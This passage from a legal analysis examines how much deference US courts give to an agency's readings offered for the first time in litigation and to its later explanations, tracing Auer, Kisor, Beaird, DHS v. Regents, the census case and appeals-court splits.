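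Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the government's current view deserved no special weight. His reason was that the government had held importantly different views within a short time, not that its view came as a surprise. He then read the regulations himself and concluded that detailers do not sell anything, because a doctor who promises to prescribe a drug may or may not do so, the pharmacist may substitute a generic version, and in any event the pharmacist makes the sale.

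The Department thus came within one vote of the result it wanted, even though all the justices had set its brief aside. If the majority was right about the text, the Department would have lost even with controlling deference, because a court cannot defer to a reading that is "flatly inconsistent" with the statute. The unfair-surprise argument has mattered more in later cases than in this one.

### Kisor's conditions for deference

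Seven years later the Court considered whether to overrule *Auer*. James Kisor, a Marine who had fought in Vietnam, applied in 1982 for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refused because its psychiatrist found that he did not have the disorder. In 2006 he asked the VA to reopen the claim, and it accepted a new diagnosis but paid benefits only from that year.

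A VA regulation allowed an earlier starting date for benefits if the agency had not considered "relevant" service records the first time. Kisor had found two records confirming that he took part in Operation Harvest Moon. A judge on the VA's appeals board held that the records were not relevant, because the VA had turned him down for lack of a diagnosis and had never disputed that he was in combat. Kisor argued that a record is relevant if it bears on any requirement for benefits. The Federal Circuit thought both readings were reasonable and deferred to the board.

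The VA's reading came from a decision of its board, so the outcome did not depend on how courts should treat briefs. But Justice Kagan's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court collected the limits on *Auer* deference, including the limits on deference to readings in briefs. Chief Justice Roberts joined that part, which gave it five votes.

A judge must first decide whether the regulation is *genuinely ambiguous* by working through its text, structure, history and purpose as if there were no agency to fall back on. Kagan expected this work to resolve many apparent ambiguities. If only one reasonable reading is left, the judge must apply it, even if the agency prefers another.

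If real doubt remains, the agency's reading must be *reasonable*, meaning it must fall within the range of meanings the judge has found open. Some courts had taken the Court's old phrase "plainly erroneous" to give agencies more freedom in interpreting regulations than in interpreting statutes. Kagan rejected that view and warned that reasonableness is "a requirement an agency can fail".

The reading must also be the agency's *official position*. It does not have to come from the head of the agency; the Court once deferred to staff memoranda published in the Federal Register. But a speech by a mid-level official or an internal note of a telephone call between employees would not be enough. The worry in *Camp* that lawyers might be speaking for an official who had never decided the question is relevant here. An agency relying on a brief needs some way to show that its policymakers stand behind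 the reading.

The question must also involve the agency's *expertise*. One of Kagan's examples was whether a traveler's jar of truffle pâté falls under the airport security rule on liquids and gels. The answer depends on why the security agency restricts liquids and what makes them dangerous, and judges know little about either. An agency has a much weaker claim to deference on common-law property terms or awards of attorney's fees, which judges know well.

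Finally, the reading must reflect the agency's *"fair and considered judgment"*, a phrase from *Auer*. This excludes convenient litigating positions and post hoc rationalizations offered to defend the agency's past action, two examples Kagan took from *Bowen* by way of *Christopher*. She also included the rule against unfair surprise, which applies to new readings whether or not they first appear in litigation. She noted that a reading that contradicts the agency's earlier one has only rarely received deference.

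The Court sent Kisor's case back because the Federal Circuit had done too little on two of these points. It had declared the regulation ambiguous after hardly trying to interpret it, and it had assumed that one board member could speak for the VA. Even the government's lawyer doubted that assumption at oral argument. The board's members, about 100 in all, decided cases individually, for a total of roughly 80,000 a year, and their decisions set no precedent.

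### The footnote on briefs

In a footnote to the last condition, Kagan cited *Bowen* for the general rule that courts do not defer to a reading that an agency first advances in a legal brief. But she added that the Court had "not entirely foreclosed" such deference, and pointed to *Auer*, where the agency was not a party and gave its views only at the Court's request.

The footnote reconciles the two cases by treating *Bowen* as the rule and *Auer* as an exception. Kagan applied *Bowen*, a case about a statute, to regulations without discussing the difference.

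In *Christopher*, Alito wrote that courts ordinarily defer to an agency's reading of its regulation, even when the agency states it in a brief, and he treated litigating positions as an exception. The agency's opponent therefore had to find a reason for suspicion. Kagan's opinion in *Kisor* changed that starting point, and an agency that relies on a new reading in a brief will now probably have to show that its case resembles *Auer*. Kagan did not discuss who has the burden, however, and she repeated *Auer*'s language about having no reason to suspect the agency.

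It is also unclear whether an agency needs both of the features Kagan mentioned. A court's request for the agency's views matters because an agency that waits for one has not chosen the lawsuit. By contrast, Alito noted in *Christopher* that the Labor Department ran a program inviting people to report private overtime cases so that it could file briefs in suitable ones. If a court's request is essential, the lack of one would have been enough to deny deference to the Department's 2009 brief. The Federal Reserve Board's brief in *Chase Bank* would meet that requirement, and Kagan cited that case elsewhere in her opinion as an example of *Auer* deference.

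Perhaps the two features are only evidence of good faith, and an agency could supply other evidence, such as internal documents showing that officials had settled on the reading before the lawsuit. The footnote neither rules out nor endorses that argument. It covers only readings advanced "for the first time" in a brief, so lawyers who repeat a position the agency has already published do not need the exception.

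Even a reading that the Court requests can surprise the people it affects, and it must still meet the other conditions.

### Gorsuch's case against Auer, and Kagan's reply

Five justices supported these conditions and agreed to keep *Auer* as precedent, but only four thought it had been correctly decided. Justice Gorsuch, joined in whole or in part by three others, would have overruled it and given agencies' interpretations only persuasive weight.

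Gorsuch's main argument came from the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to "determine the meaning" of an agency's action. He thought a judge who believes one reading is best but adopts another because the agency prefers it has let the agency determine the meaning. He compared this to a judge who must determine a criminal sentence but defers to the government's reasonable recommendation and imposes a longer one than he thinks right.

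Kagan replied that the Act does not specify how a court should determine the meaning of an ambiguous rule. She reasoned that if Congress wants agencies to resolve such ambiguities, a court can do its duty by checking whether the agency's answer is reasonable. She presumed that Congress usually does want this, largely because of agencies' expertise and accountability, the same reasons behind *Chevron*. Gorsuch objected that if the Act left the method open, courts could just as well treat the agency as always right.

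Kagan and Gorsuch also disagreed about history. The Court had announced the deferential rule in 1945, a year before Congress passed the Act, and Kagan argued that Congress had meant to restate the existing law of judicial review. Gorsuch answered that the 1945 passage was an aside in a wartime price-control case, which the Court had already resolved from the text. The Court did not cite the passage again until 1965, so it was hardly settled law in 1946.

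Gorsuch has the stronger argument about the text. Kagan's answer depends on a presumption about what Congress wants, and the Act mentions no such presumption. When the Court later overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, it read the same section much as he had.

Gorsuch and Kagan also disagreed about public comment. An agency must usually invite comments before it changes a binding regulation, but not before it interprets one. Gorsuch argued that if courts have to accept the interpretation, the agency can in effect rewrite its regulation without hearing from anyone. He mentioned interpretations that appear only in a legal brief. Kagan answered that the agency can enforce only the regulation itself, and that courts have the final say on what it means. Gorsuch did not think this made the interpretation any less binding, because courts can also strike down regulations, and everyone agrees that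 regulations are binding until a court does so.

For briefs, Kagan's conditions are a better answer to this objection than her argument is. If courts seldom defer to a new reading in a brief, an agency gains little by using a brief to avoid public comment.

Gorsuch also thought *Auer* was hard to reconcile with the Constitution, which gives judges the power to interpret the law. Congress cannot order courts to adopt its view of a statute it has already passed, and he saw no reason why an agency should have that power over a regulation. Kagan responded that judges keep control of interpretation as long as they properly apply the conditions for deference.

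Kagan and Gorsuch disagreed most sharply about authorship. Kagan compared a regulation to an unclear memo or email, which one would naturally ask the writer to explain. Gorsuch replied that officials leave and administrations change, so *Auer* is more like asking a computer's current user to explain an email someone else sent from it years ago. He also objected that the public is bound by what a regulation's words mean, whatever its drafters privately intended. Kagan had already conceded that her comparison works poorly when much time has passed or the agency has changed its view. It is therefore especially weak for a brief filed decades after the regulation, as in *Christopher*.

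Scalia had worried that deference rewards agencies for writing vague regulations, but Kagan found "scarcely an anecdote" to support this. She quoted two scholars, one of whom had reviewed thousands of rules in government, who knew of no regulation that an agency had written vaguely because of *Auer*. Gorsuch thought this missed the point, because a vague regulation increases the agency's power whether or not the agency meant it to be vague.

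Kagan had a majority for keeping the precedent. The Court had applied the doctrine in dozens of cases and lower courts had done so in thousands, so overruling it could reopen the meaning of many regulations. Congress could also have ended the practice at any time and had not. Gorsuch responded that the Court could abandon the method and still let past rulings on particular regulations stand, which is roughly how it later treated its *Chevron* decisions. He called the surviving doctrine "zombified" and found it odd to invoke respect for precedent while vacating a judgment whose only fault was that it had followed *Auer*.

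Roberts thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. He suggested that when an agency meets all of Kagan's conditions, any reasonable court would usually find its reading persuasive anyway. Justice Kavanaugh, who wanted to overrule *Auer*, expected that judges who used every interpretive tool would almost always reach a best reading and not need to defer. He compared judges to umpires at Wrigley Field, who do not defer to the Cubs manager about the ground rules. If he and Roberts are right, the choice between controlling deference and persuasive weight will change the outcome of few cases, and of even fewer in which the agency first offers its reading in a brief.

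### Beaird and the sentencing guidelines

Gorsuch predicted in *Kisor* that the Supreme Court would have to return to *Auer*. The Court has since taken up a closely related rule from criminal law. In *Beaird v. United States* (2026), it agreed to decide whether *Stinson v. United States* (1993) still correctly states how much deference courts owe to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary on its guidelines. The justices heard argument on October 13, 2026, and had apparently not ruled by early December.

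The Sentencing Commission is an independent agency within the judicial branch. Its guidelines recommend a range of sentences for each federal crime, which judges must consider but need not follow, and its commentary explains how to apply them. In October 2022, Dallas police caught Kendrick Beaird, who had four felony convictions, with a pistol he was not allowed to own. The guidelines recommend a longer sentence if such a gun can accept a "large capacity magazine". They do not define the phrase, but the commentary applies it to magazines that hold more than 15 rounds. Beaird's held 17. His recommended range was 63 to 78 months, and the judge sentenced him to 72. He argues that 17 rounds is an ordinary magazine size on today's market and that the judge should not have deferred to the commentary.

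In *Stinson* the Court had treated the commentary like an agency's reading of its own regulation and applied the 1945 rule to it. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reported that the appeals courts have divided over how *Kisor* affects that decision. Some now apply Kagan's conditions to the commentary. Others still follow *Stinson* unchanged because, according to ArentFox Schiff's law-firm alert *Who Gets the Last Word?*, *Kisor* concerned an executive agency and the majority did not mention *Stinson*. The Fifth Circuit, which heard Beaird's appeal, lets the commentary control even where the guideline is unambiguous.

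The government did not defend that position. In their *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues argued that *Stinson* had adopted the 1945 rule with all its limits, including those Kagan later spelled out. The Court therefore appointed a private lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend *Stinson* as it stands.

Beaird himself may gain little even if he wins, because the trial judge had announced that Beaird would get the same sentence whatever the guidelines recommended. Sauer and colleagues pointed out that all three appeals courts that had applied *Kisor* to arguments like his had rejected them.

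At the argument, Gorsuch worried about the consequences for *Loper Bright* and asked why other agencies would not claim the power to issue binding interpretations if the Commission has it. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported that his colleagues seemed less troubled. According to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant, because it concerned executive agencies interpreting statutes, while the Commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives advice that judges may reject. Alito asked Beaird's lawyer how judges would decide what counts as a large magazine without the commentary, and was unconvinced by the suggestion that they compare it with the average gun.

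The effect on *Auer* will depend on how the Court reaches its result. If it applies *Kisor*'s conditions to the commentary, it will be treating *Auer* as good law two years after *Loper Bright*, which would badly weaken the claim that *Loper Bright* already ended *Auer* deference. If it rejects deference to the commentary because judges must always interpret legal texts for themselves, *Auer* would be hard to preserve, since *Stinson* rests on the same 1945 rule. But the Court agreed to consider only *Stinson*, and it could follow Roberts and rely on the Commission's unusual position. The case would then reveal little about deference to the Labor Department or the VA.

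None of this bears directly on readings an agency first offers in litigation. The Commission proposed its explanation of large magazines in 2006, invited public comment on it, adopted it by a majority vote and sent it to Congress, sixteen years before Beaird's arrest. The Commission does not prosecute anyone, so it had no case to win, and a gun owner could have looked up the 15-round limit beforehand. The justices can decide how much weight to give such a text without considering Kagan's footnote. Only a ruling that ended *Auer* deference altogether would affect new readings in briefs, because it would remove the narrow exception Kagan left for them.

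## Department of Homeland Security v. Regents (2020): when the agency itself explains later

In most of the cases so far, lawyers supplied the late reason or reading, and judges could object that Congress had given the decision to somebody else. That objection does not apply when the head of the agency signs the later explanation. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered such an explanation, from a cabinet secretary defending her predecessor's decision to end an immigration program.

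### The two memoranda

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). People who had come to the country as children and had no legal status could apply to have the government put off deporting them for two years at a time. They could also get permission to work and qualify for Social Security and Medicare. About 700,000 people took part. In 2014 DHS announced a similar program for up to 4.3 million parents of citizens and permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued, and the Fifth Circuit blocked the program. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the Fifth Circuit's ruling in place.

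In September 2017, after a change of president, Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised DHS that DACA had the same legal defects as the program for parents. The next day Elaine Duke, the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, issued a memorandum ending DACA. She summarized the court rulings and Sessions's letter, then concluded that the program should end, without adding any reasons of her own. DHS would accept no new applications and would let most existing grants expire.

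Challengers won in three district courts. The court in Washington, D.C., found Duke's account of the legal problem too conclusory, but in April 2018 it put its order on hold for 90 days so that DHS could reissue the memorandum with a fuller explanation. The new DHS Secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded in June 2018 with a memorandum in which she declined "to disturb" Duke's decision and gave three reasons for thinking it sound. The first, which Duke had also given, was that DACA was illegal. The second was that its legality was at least in serious doubt, and that DHS should avoid legally questionable policies. The third was a group of policy arguments: relief for a whole class of people should come from Congress, DHS preferred to decide case by case, and it wanted to show that it would enforce the law against everyone.

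### Explaining the old decision or making a new one

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the district court's ruling had left Nielsen with two options. She could elaborate on the reasons Duke had given, without adding new ones. Or she could make a new decision to end DACA, without being limited to Duke's reasons, as long as she followed the procedures for a new decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had taken the second course in 1945, when it again ruled against the managers in *Chenery*, this time on new grounds.

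Roberts concluded that Nielsen had chosen to elaborate on Duke's decision. She had written that she was leaving that decision alone, and the government's lawyers then asked the district court to leave it in place. The majority therefore considered only Duke's stated reason, illegality. None of Nielsen's policy arguments appeared in Duke's memorandum, Sessions's letter or the Fifth Circuit's legal analysis.

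Nielsen's argument about legal doubt was closer to what Duke had written, but Roberts excluded it too. An official who concludes that a program is illegal presumably has to act, but one who only doubts its legality can choose to leave it running. Duke had never said whether she would end a program that was only legally doubtful, so Nielsen was answering that question for the first time.

That left Duke's memorandum, which the majority found inadequate. By statute, the Attorney General's view of the law bound her, so the justices did not decide whether DACA was legal. But the legal objection concerned work permits and benefits, and Duke had not considered withdrawing those while still protecting people from deportation, as she could have done. (Eidelson (2020), who co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers, says in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* that Roberts's reasoning on this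 point closely tracks that brief.) She also had not considered people who had started degrees, bought homes or opened businesses because they were counting on DACA. DHS had the power to end the program, as all parties agreed, but it had to do so properly.

Leaving out Nielsen's memorandum mattered because she had at least addressed people's reliance on DACA. But she had weighed that reliance against the program's "questionable legality" and her other reasons for ending it, and the majority could hardly have accepted her conclusion while excluding most of those reasons.

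### Is the rule only about lawyers?

Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that the ban on post hoc rationalizations stops courts from upholding an agency's action on grounds supplied by lawyers or by the judges themselves, citing *Burlington Truck Lines* and several later cases. He also quoted a D.C. Circuit opinion by Judge Merrick Garland saying that the rule "is not a time barrier" that prevents an agency from explaining more after its first decision. Nielsen was the Cabinet secretary whose office Congress had put in charge, and Kavanaugh saw little sense in ignoring her official explanation and then sending the case back so that the same department could explain itself. He expected DHS to relabel her memorandum and issue it again.

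Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". In the 1971 case about a highway through a park, the Court had rejected affidavits from the officials themselves. He also defended the rule on practical grounds. If an agency must make a new decision before it relies on new reasons, the public and the parties can respond to it fully and in good time, people can be more confident that the reasons are not just convenient litigating positions, and courts can review one fixed explanation instead of chasing "a moving target". DHS gave its new reasons nine months after Duke acted, after three courts had found fault with the old ones.

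Kavanaugh has the stronger argument about delegation. The Court refused to defer to the lawyers in *Camp* because Congress had entrusted the banking laws to the Comptroller. That reasoning doesn't justify ignoring a Secretary whom Congress did entrust with immigration policy. The line about timing is also not quite accurate, since Roberts allowed an agency to expand later on its original reason and ruled out only a new reason for an old decision.

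The worry about a moving target is his weakest practical ground. Nielsen's memorandum appeared two years before the Supreme Court ruled, so the challengers had plenty of time to respond. A district court had also asked for further explanation, though only of why DACA was unlawful.

Accountability is a better reason. Duke had presented the end of DACA as legally required. Nielsen added that DHS would want to end it anyway, but she let Duke's decision stand. If she had made a new decision, she would have had to take responsibility for ending the program by choice, much as the Commission had to do for its policy after the remand in *Chenery*.

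The suspicion about litigating positions has some force too. Nielsen had inherited a policy that was losing in court, and she wrote her memorandum knowing what the judges had objected to. The Court had warned in *Camp* that an official who has already approved something is under pressure to find it lawful. But Nielsen would have felt the same pressure if she had issued a new decision, which the majority would have allowed. A new decision commits an official to her reasons, but it doesn't prove that she would have thought of them without the lawsuit.

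Kavanaugh's second argument relied on the difference between orders and rules. An order settles what somebody owes or is owed for past events, so a court naturally looks at what happened in that proceeding, whereas a rule applies to the future. If DHS could now give good reasons for ending DACA, he thought it should not matter whether the latest explanation was two years old or three. He classified Nielsen's memorandum as a rule in its own right. Roberts replied in a footnote that the Court regularly applied the principle to rules and that even the government had not proposed exempting them.

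Kavanaugh predicted that the only practical consequence would be some delay. But Justice Alito, also dissenting, complained that the courts had kept DACA alive for an entire presidential term without ever holding that DHS could not end it. Seven months after the ruling, a president who supported the program took office. The delay therefore seriously harmed the administration, though Nielsen could have avoided much of it by issuing a new decision in June 2018. She would have faced new lawsuits, but they would have been about the reasons DHS actually wanted to defend.

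### A timely reason that the Court did not believe

A reason given at the time of a decision can still be a pretext. A year before *Regents*, Roberts wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. In the March 2018 memorandum announcing the question, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wrote that he was adding it because the Justice Department had asked for better citizenship data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act.

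The *Chenery* rule did not bar the government's defense of the question, because the government relied on the reason Ross had given. Roberts and four conservative colleagues found that Ross had reasonably weighed the value of the data against the risk that fewer households would respond. But Roberts and the four liberal justices still sent the matter back, because Ross's stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

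The evidence was unusually detailed. Ross began working to restore the question about a week after he took office, and nothing suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but considered it his own job to "find the best rationale". He first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to request it, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter the Justice Department eventually sent. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

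Some of this came out because Ross filed a second memorandum after the lawsuits began. In it, he disclosed that he had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. This account was more candid than his first, and it led the challengers to ask for the rest of the file. The two sides eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Under *Regents*, Ross could not have used a second memorandum to supply a new justification for his decision, but the courts could use it as evidence of how he had decided.

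Roberts limited the ruling. He saw nothing improper in an official arriving with a preferred policy and asking staff to find legal support for it, and he accepted that agencies often have political reasons they do not mention. Judges may look behind the stated reason only after a strong showing of bad faith. But Ross had given only one reason, and it did not fit the evidence.

Justice Thomas, joined by Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He warned that political opponents can easily allege pretext, and that courts could sink into an "endless morass of discovery". That risk is real, and it is a good argument for the approach in *Regents*, because a judge can compare two memoranda without questioning anybody about their motives. But that comparison catches only reasons given late, so it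 would not have caught Ross's.

Thomas hoped that the census case would prove an aberration, but it has not. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the President's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve for cause, Roberts repeated a line from the census case that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* says Roberts asked whether the alleged misconduct truly implied that the governor was unfit or was an excuse to install someone the President preferred. Thomas would have presumed that the President's reasons were valid. Just Security argues that the majority thereby allowed courts to examine a president's motives, but acknowledges a narrower reading, that the majority only set a high standard for "cause". On either reading, *Cook* concerned a president's power to dismiss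 an official and did not change the rule about an agency's later reasons.

### When a court may skip the remand

In *Regents*, sending the matter back made sense because DHS had real choices left. Cases are harder when the agency has made a mistake but seems certain to reach the same result again. A judge can easily overestimate that certainty, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) shows. The appeals court in that case had upheld a banker's punishment despite two legal errors.

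The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) blamed Harry Calcutt for three kinds of harm to his bank: a $30,000 write-off on one loan, $6.4 million in losses on other loans to the same group of family businesses, and the cost of investigators, auditors and lawyers. The appeals court held that the FDIC should have counted only harm that Calcutt had proximately caused, meaning harm linked closely enough to his conduct. That included the $30,000 but only part of the $6.4 million, and none of the professional fees. The FDIC had therefore chosen its penalties with a much larger harm in mind. It might well have chosen the same penalties again, since it had also found that Calcutt concealed documents and gave false testimony. But it had never considered what penalties the smaller harm deserved, and the justices unanimously left that decision to the FDIC.

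The Fifth Circuit read *Calcutt* to mean that a court may skip the remand only if the law required the agency to act as it did. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a case about flavored e-cigarette liquids, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) held that this reading was too strict. It also declined to go as far as *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) might suggest. In *Sanders* the Court had applied the ordinary civil rule on *harmless error*, under which judges disregard mistakes that did not affect the result. Taken to its extreme, that rule would let a court uphold any flawed decision it expected the agency to repeat, which would leave little of the *Chenery* rule.

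Justice Alito, writing for the Court, based a middle position on the wording of the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress told judges to take "due account" of the rule on prejudicial error, which he read as an instruction to adapt the civil rule to agencies rather than copy it whole. Under the adapted rule, courts excuse a mistake that clearly made no difference, but generally not one that the agency could probably overcome with better reasoning.

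The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fell somewhere in between. It argued that ignoring the marketing plans it had promised to consider was harmless because it later rejected other applicants with very similar plans. Like Nielsen's memorandum, these rejections came after the decision, but the FDA cited them to show that the omission had made no difference, not to supply a new ground. The FDA's actual decisions are better evidence of that than a lawyer's prediction. But the FDA had already concluded that such plans could not rescue an otherwise inadequate application, so it did not consider the later plans with an open mind.

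Alito noted that the FDA had cited no case in which the Court excused a mistake about the governing law because of a later agency decision. Bagley, in Notice & Comment, found this puzzling, because no statute required the FDA to read the plans and its mistake was to break its own promise. The Court did not say whether the error was harmless. By oral argument the FDA was asking only for the correct test, so the justices sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to apply a test they had only partly described. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) concluded that the rule was still not clearly defined. Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026), a supplement to their casebook, lists no later Supreme Court case under arbitrary and capricious review.

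None of this has made it easier for an agency's lawyers to replace the agency's stated reason with another. In a Fifth Circuit case that Casemine summarizes, the Department of Health and Human Services had told a doctor that he was "not eligible" to have a decision reconsidered. Its lawyers argued in court that the department had turned him down for lack of new evidence, and the judges refused to uphold the decision on that basis.

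The rule may be weaker where the only question is what a statute means. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* reports that Judge Henderson of the D.C. Circuit has suggested that *Chenery* may not cover pure questions of statutory interpretation after *Loper Bright*. Thomas took a similar view in his *Regents* dissent, arguing that the case should have ended with the Court agreeing with Sessions that DACA was unlawful, however little Duke had written about it. A court could in principle decide for itself whether DACA was lawful, but it could not decide for DHS that case-by-case relief was better policy.

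## What weight a litigating position can carry today: the appeals courts and Loper Bright

When the only question is what a statute means, an agency's lawyers can always argue for a reading that nobody at the agency had written down before. In *Bowen*, the Supreme Court ruled out controlling deference to such a reading but did not discuss whether it could still get persuasive weight because it came from the agency. The federal appeals courts disagreed on that question.

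### Insider trades that made no money

The Second Circuit's *SEC v. Rosenthal* (2011) concerned trades by a family investment fund. In 2005 Amir Rosenthal, an associate at a large law firm, traded for the fund on tips about two planned corporate deals. One tip came from a family friend at Ernst & Young and the other from his brother Ayal, who worked at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Neither deal went through, and the trades made no profit and avoided no loss. The brothers pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sued them for civil penalties. The trial court ordered Amir to pay $600,000 for five violations and Ayal to pay $120,000 for two.

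The penalty provision for insider trading limits the penalty to three times the profit gained or the loss avoided. The brothers had neither made a profit nor avoided a loss, so their maximum penalty under it was zero, and the SEC relied instead on a more general provision with a different scale of maximum penalties. That provision does not cover violations "subject to a penalty" under the insider-trading provision. The SEC argued that the brothers were not subject to such a penalty because no court could award one. The brothers replied that people are subject to a penalty as soon as they trade on inside information.

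The SEC cited *Auer*, which had also depended on the meaning of "subject to". The dictionary the Supreme Court used there gave "liable" as one meaning, which the SEC took to mean legally bound to pay. The Second Circuit thought the Supreme Court had meant it more loosely, as being in a position to incur a penalty or deduction, whether or not anyone imposes it.

The Second Circuit refused Chevron deference because the SEC had not stated its reading in an earlier rule or regulation. It said courts should still follow a position adopted in litigation "to the extent persuasive", but it did not find this one persuasive. The insider-trading provision defines the forbidden conduct in one subsection and caps the penalty in another, so a trader can be subject to a penalty under it even when the cap is zero. The judges admitted that the text did not exclude the SEC's reading, and they turned to the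 history. In 1988 Congress asked the SEC whether it needed new penalties for violations other than insider trading, and in 1990, after the SEC responded, Congress passed the general penalty provision. The court vacated the brothers' penalties under that general provision.

The court found the text ambiguous, so the SEC might well have kept the penalties if it had first adopted its reading in a regulation and claimed Chevron deference. The court was willing to consider the reading's persuasive weight, but that did not help the SEC.

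### The moose hunters of Chistochina

Judge Tashima gave the Ninth Circuit's stricter answer in *State of Alaska v. Federal Subsistence Board* (2008). Federal law gives rural Alaskans priority for subsistence hunting on federal land, and the Federal Subsistence Board decides which communities have customarily hunted which animals, and where. Chistochina, a village of 93 people, already had this priority for moose in one part of a game unit of about 10,000 square miles. In 2005 the Board extended it to the federal land in the rest of the unit. The state objected that the evidence supported the priority in only about 2,500 square miles.

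In court, the Board's lawyers offered two new readings. A regulation required the Board to identify a community's use of specific "wildlife populations", and the lawyers argued that "population" meant "species". They also argued that the Board could give villagers priority for moose anywhere once they had shown that they hunted moose in one place. Tashima gave these readings neither Chevron deference nor Skidmore weight, citing *Bowen*. He wrote that the Ninth Circuit does not defer to litigating positions "unmoored from any official agency interpretation".

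He then rejected both on their merits. The lawyers' second reading would have let the Board give one village priority across the whole state. It also did not match what the Board had done, since its staff had examined whether the villagers took moose in each part of the unit. That work would have been pointless if hunting anywhere had been enough.

The Board still won, on grounds that appeared in its own records. It had found that the villagers hunted in all three parts of the unit, and it did not want to draw a separate map for every village. The state itself had once urged the Board not to divide units into a patchwork. The Board had said only that a new area would bring "no additional benefit to management", but Tashima thought its reasoning was clear enough to uphold the decision.

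The agency lost in the court that was willing to give its litigating position weight and won in the court that refused. In both cases the judges interpreted the text themselves and found the lawyers' reading wrong. The cases are not fully comparable, because *Alaska* was mainly about a regulation. The government might have asked for *Auer* deference there, though a reading invented to defend the Board's own decision would have been a poor candidate.

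### Hubbard's survey

Hubbard found in 2013 that the disagreement was widespread and that no court had acknowledged it. In cases where an agency was a party and had not first argued its reading before a separate tribunal, the Second, Sixth, Eleventh, D.C. and Federal Circuits had been willing to give the reading persuasive weight, while the Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth had given it none. The Sixth Circuit appears in both groups because its full court accepted the idea in 2003 and a panel rejected it two years later without citing the earlier case. The panel wrote that Skidmore did not cover "a line of reasoning that an agency could have, but has not yet, adopted".

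Some of the refusals are weaker than they look. The Third and Fifth Circuits never mentioned Skidmore, perhaps because the agencies had not asked for it. Hubbard suspects that agencies sometimes deliberately ask only for Chevron deference, since some judges treat Skidmore weight as no more than the hearing any litigant would get.

He also says the courts that considered giving weight to the agency's reading split evenly on whether to adopt it. The agency won two of the five cases he lists and lost three. Five cases are far too few to establish a rate, but eligibility for persuasive weight did not guarantee success.

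### Is there anything left to defer to?

Hubbard thinks all the appeals courts should consider giving litigating positions persuasive weight. He argues first that the courts that refuse to do so have misread *Bowen*. In 1988 most lawyers believed that *Chevron* had displaced *Skidmore*, so the justices had no reason to address *Skidmore*. They refused deference because Congress had delegated authority to the official and not to counsel. Persuasive weight doesn't require delegation, because it depends on what an agency knows.

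Hubbard is right that *Bowen* did not settle the question. But *Camp*, which the *Bowen* Court quoted, also relied on the official's expertise, and that reason applies directly to persuasive weight. Hubbard answers that the Supreme Court has trusted agency lawyers to speak for their agencies since *Auer*, and he notes that the justices wrote of deferring to a "legal brief", not just an "amicus brief". This reads too much into one phrase, because the agency was an amicus in each of those cases. Six years after he wrote, the Court in *Kisor* treated *Auer* as an exception to *Bowen*.

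Hubbard next compares the briefs agencies file as parties with those they file as amici. All six circuits that had considered whether to give persuasive weight to readings in amicus briefs did so, including three that denied it to agencies as parties. The same lawyers write both kinds of brief, and an agency can have a great deal at stake as an amicus. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, filed amicus briefs in two cases that would determine how much power it had, because they concerned whether federal drug-labeling law overrides lawsuits under state law. Hubbard concedes that a party has an additional motive, since it will probably lose if it offers a reading that goes against its side.

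The comparison shows that an amicus brief is not automatically trustworthy, but it gives no reason to trust a party's brief. The Seventh Circuit said that an agency that has merely filed a lawsuit is in the same position as the Justice Department's Antitrust Division when it sues under the Sherman Act. Nobody thinks judges owe the Division deference about what that Act means. But the Seventh Circuit did give weight to an amicus brief that an agency had filed in a different circuit twenty years earlier. The agency could not have written that brief to win the later case, so it was more like an old bulletin than a litigating position.

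Finally, Hubbard argued that it would be more efficient for judges to take the agency's view seriously the first time. Under a 2005 decision known as *Brand X*, an agency that lost on an ambiguous statute could issue a regulation adopting the reading the court had rejected, and later courts would have to accept it under *Chevron*. One study found that agencies reinstated about 80 percent of the rules that courts had struck down as arbitrary, and Hubbard assumed a similar rate here. His argument was reasonable in 2013, but it depended entirely on *Chevron* and is now obsolete.

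Justice Scalia made a more basic objection in a 2011 dissent that Hubbard quotes. If an agency has persuaded a judge, he wrote, there is "no room for deferral—only for agreement", and calling this deference causes confusion. On this view, the Second Circuit's promise to follow a litigating position as far as it persuades gives an agency no more than the Rosenthals already had.

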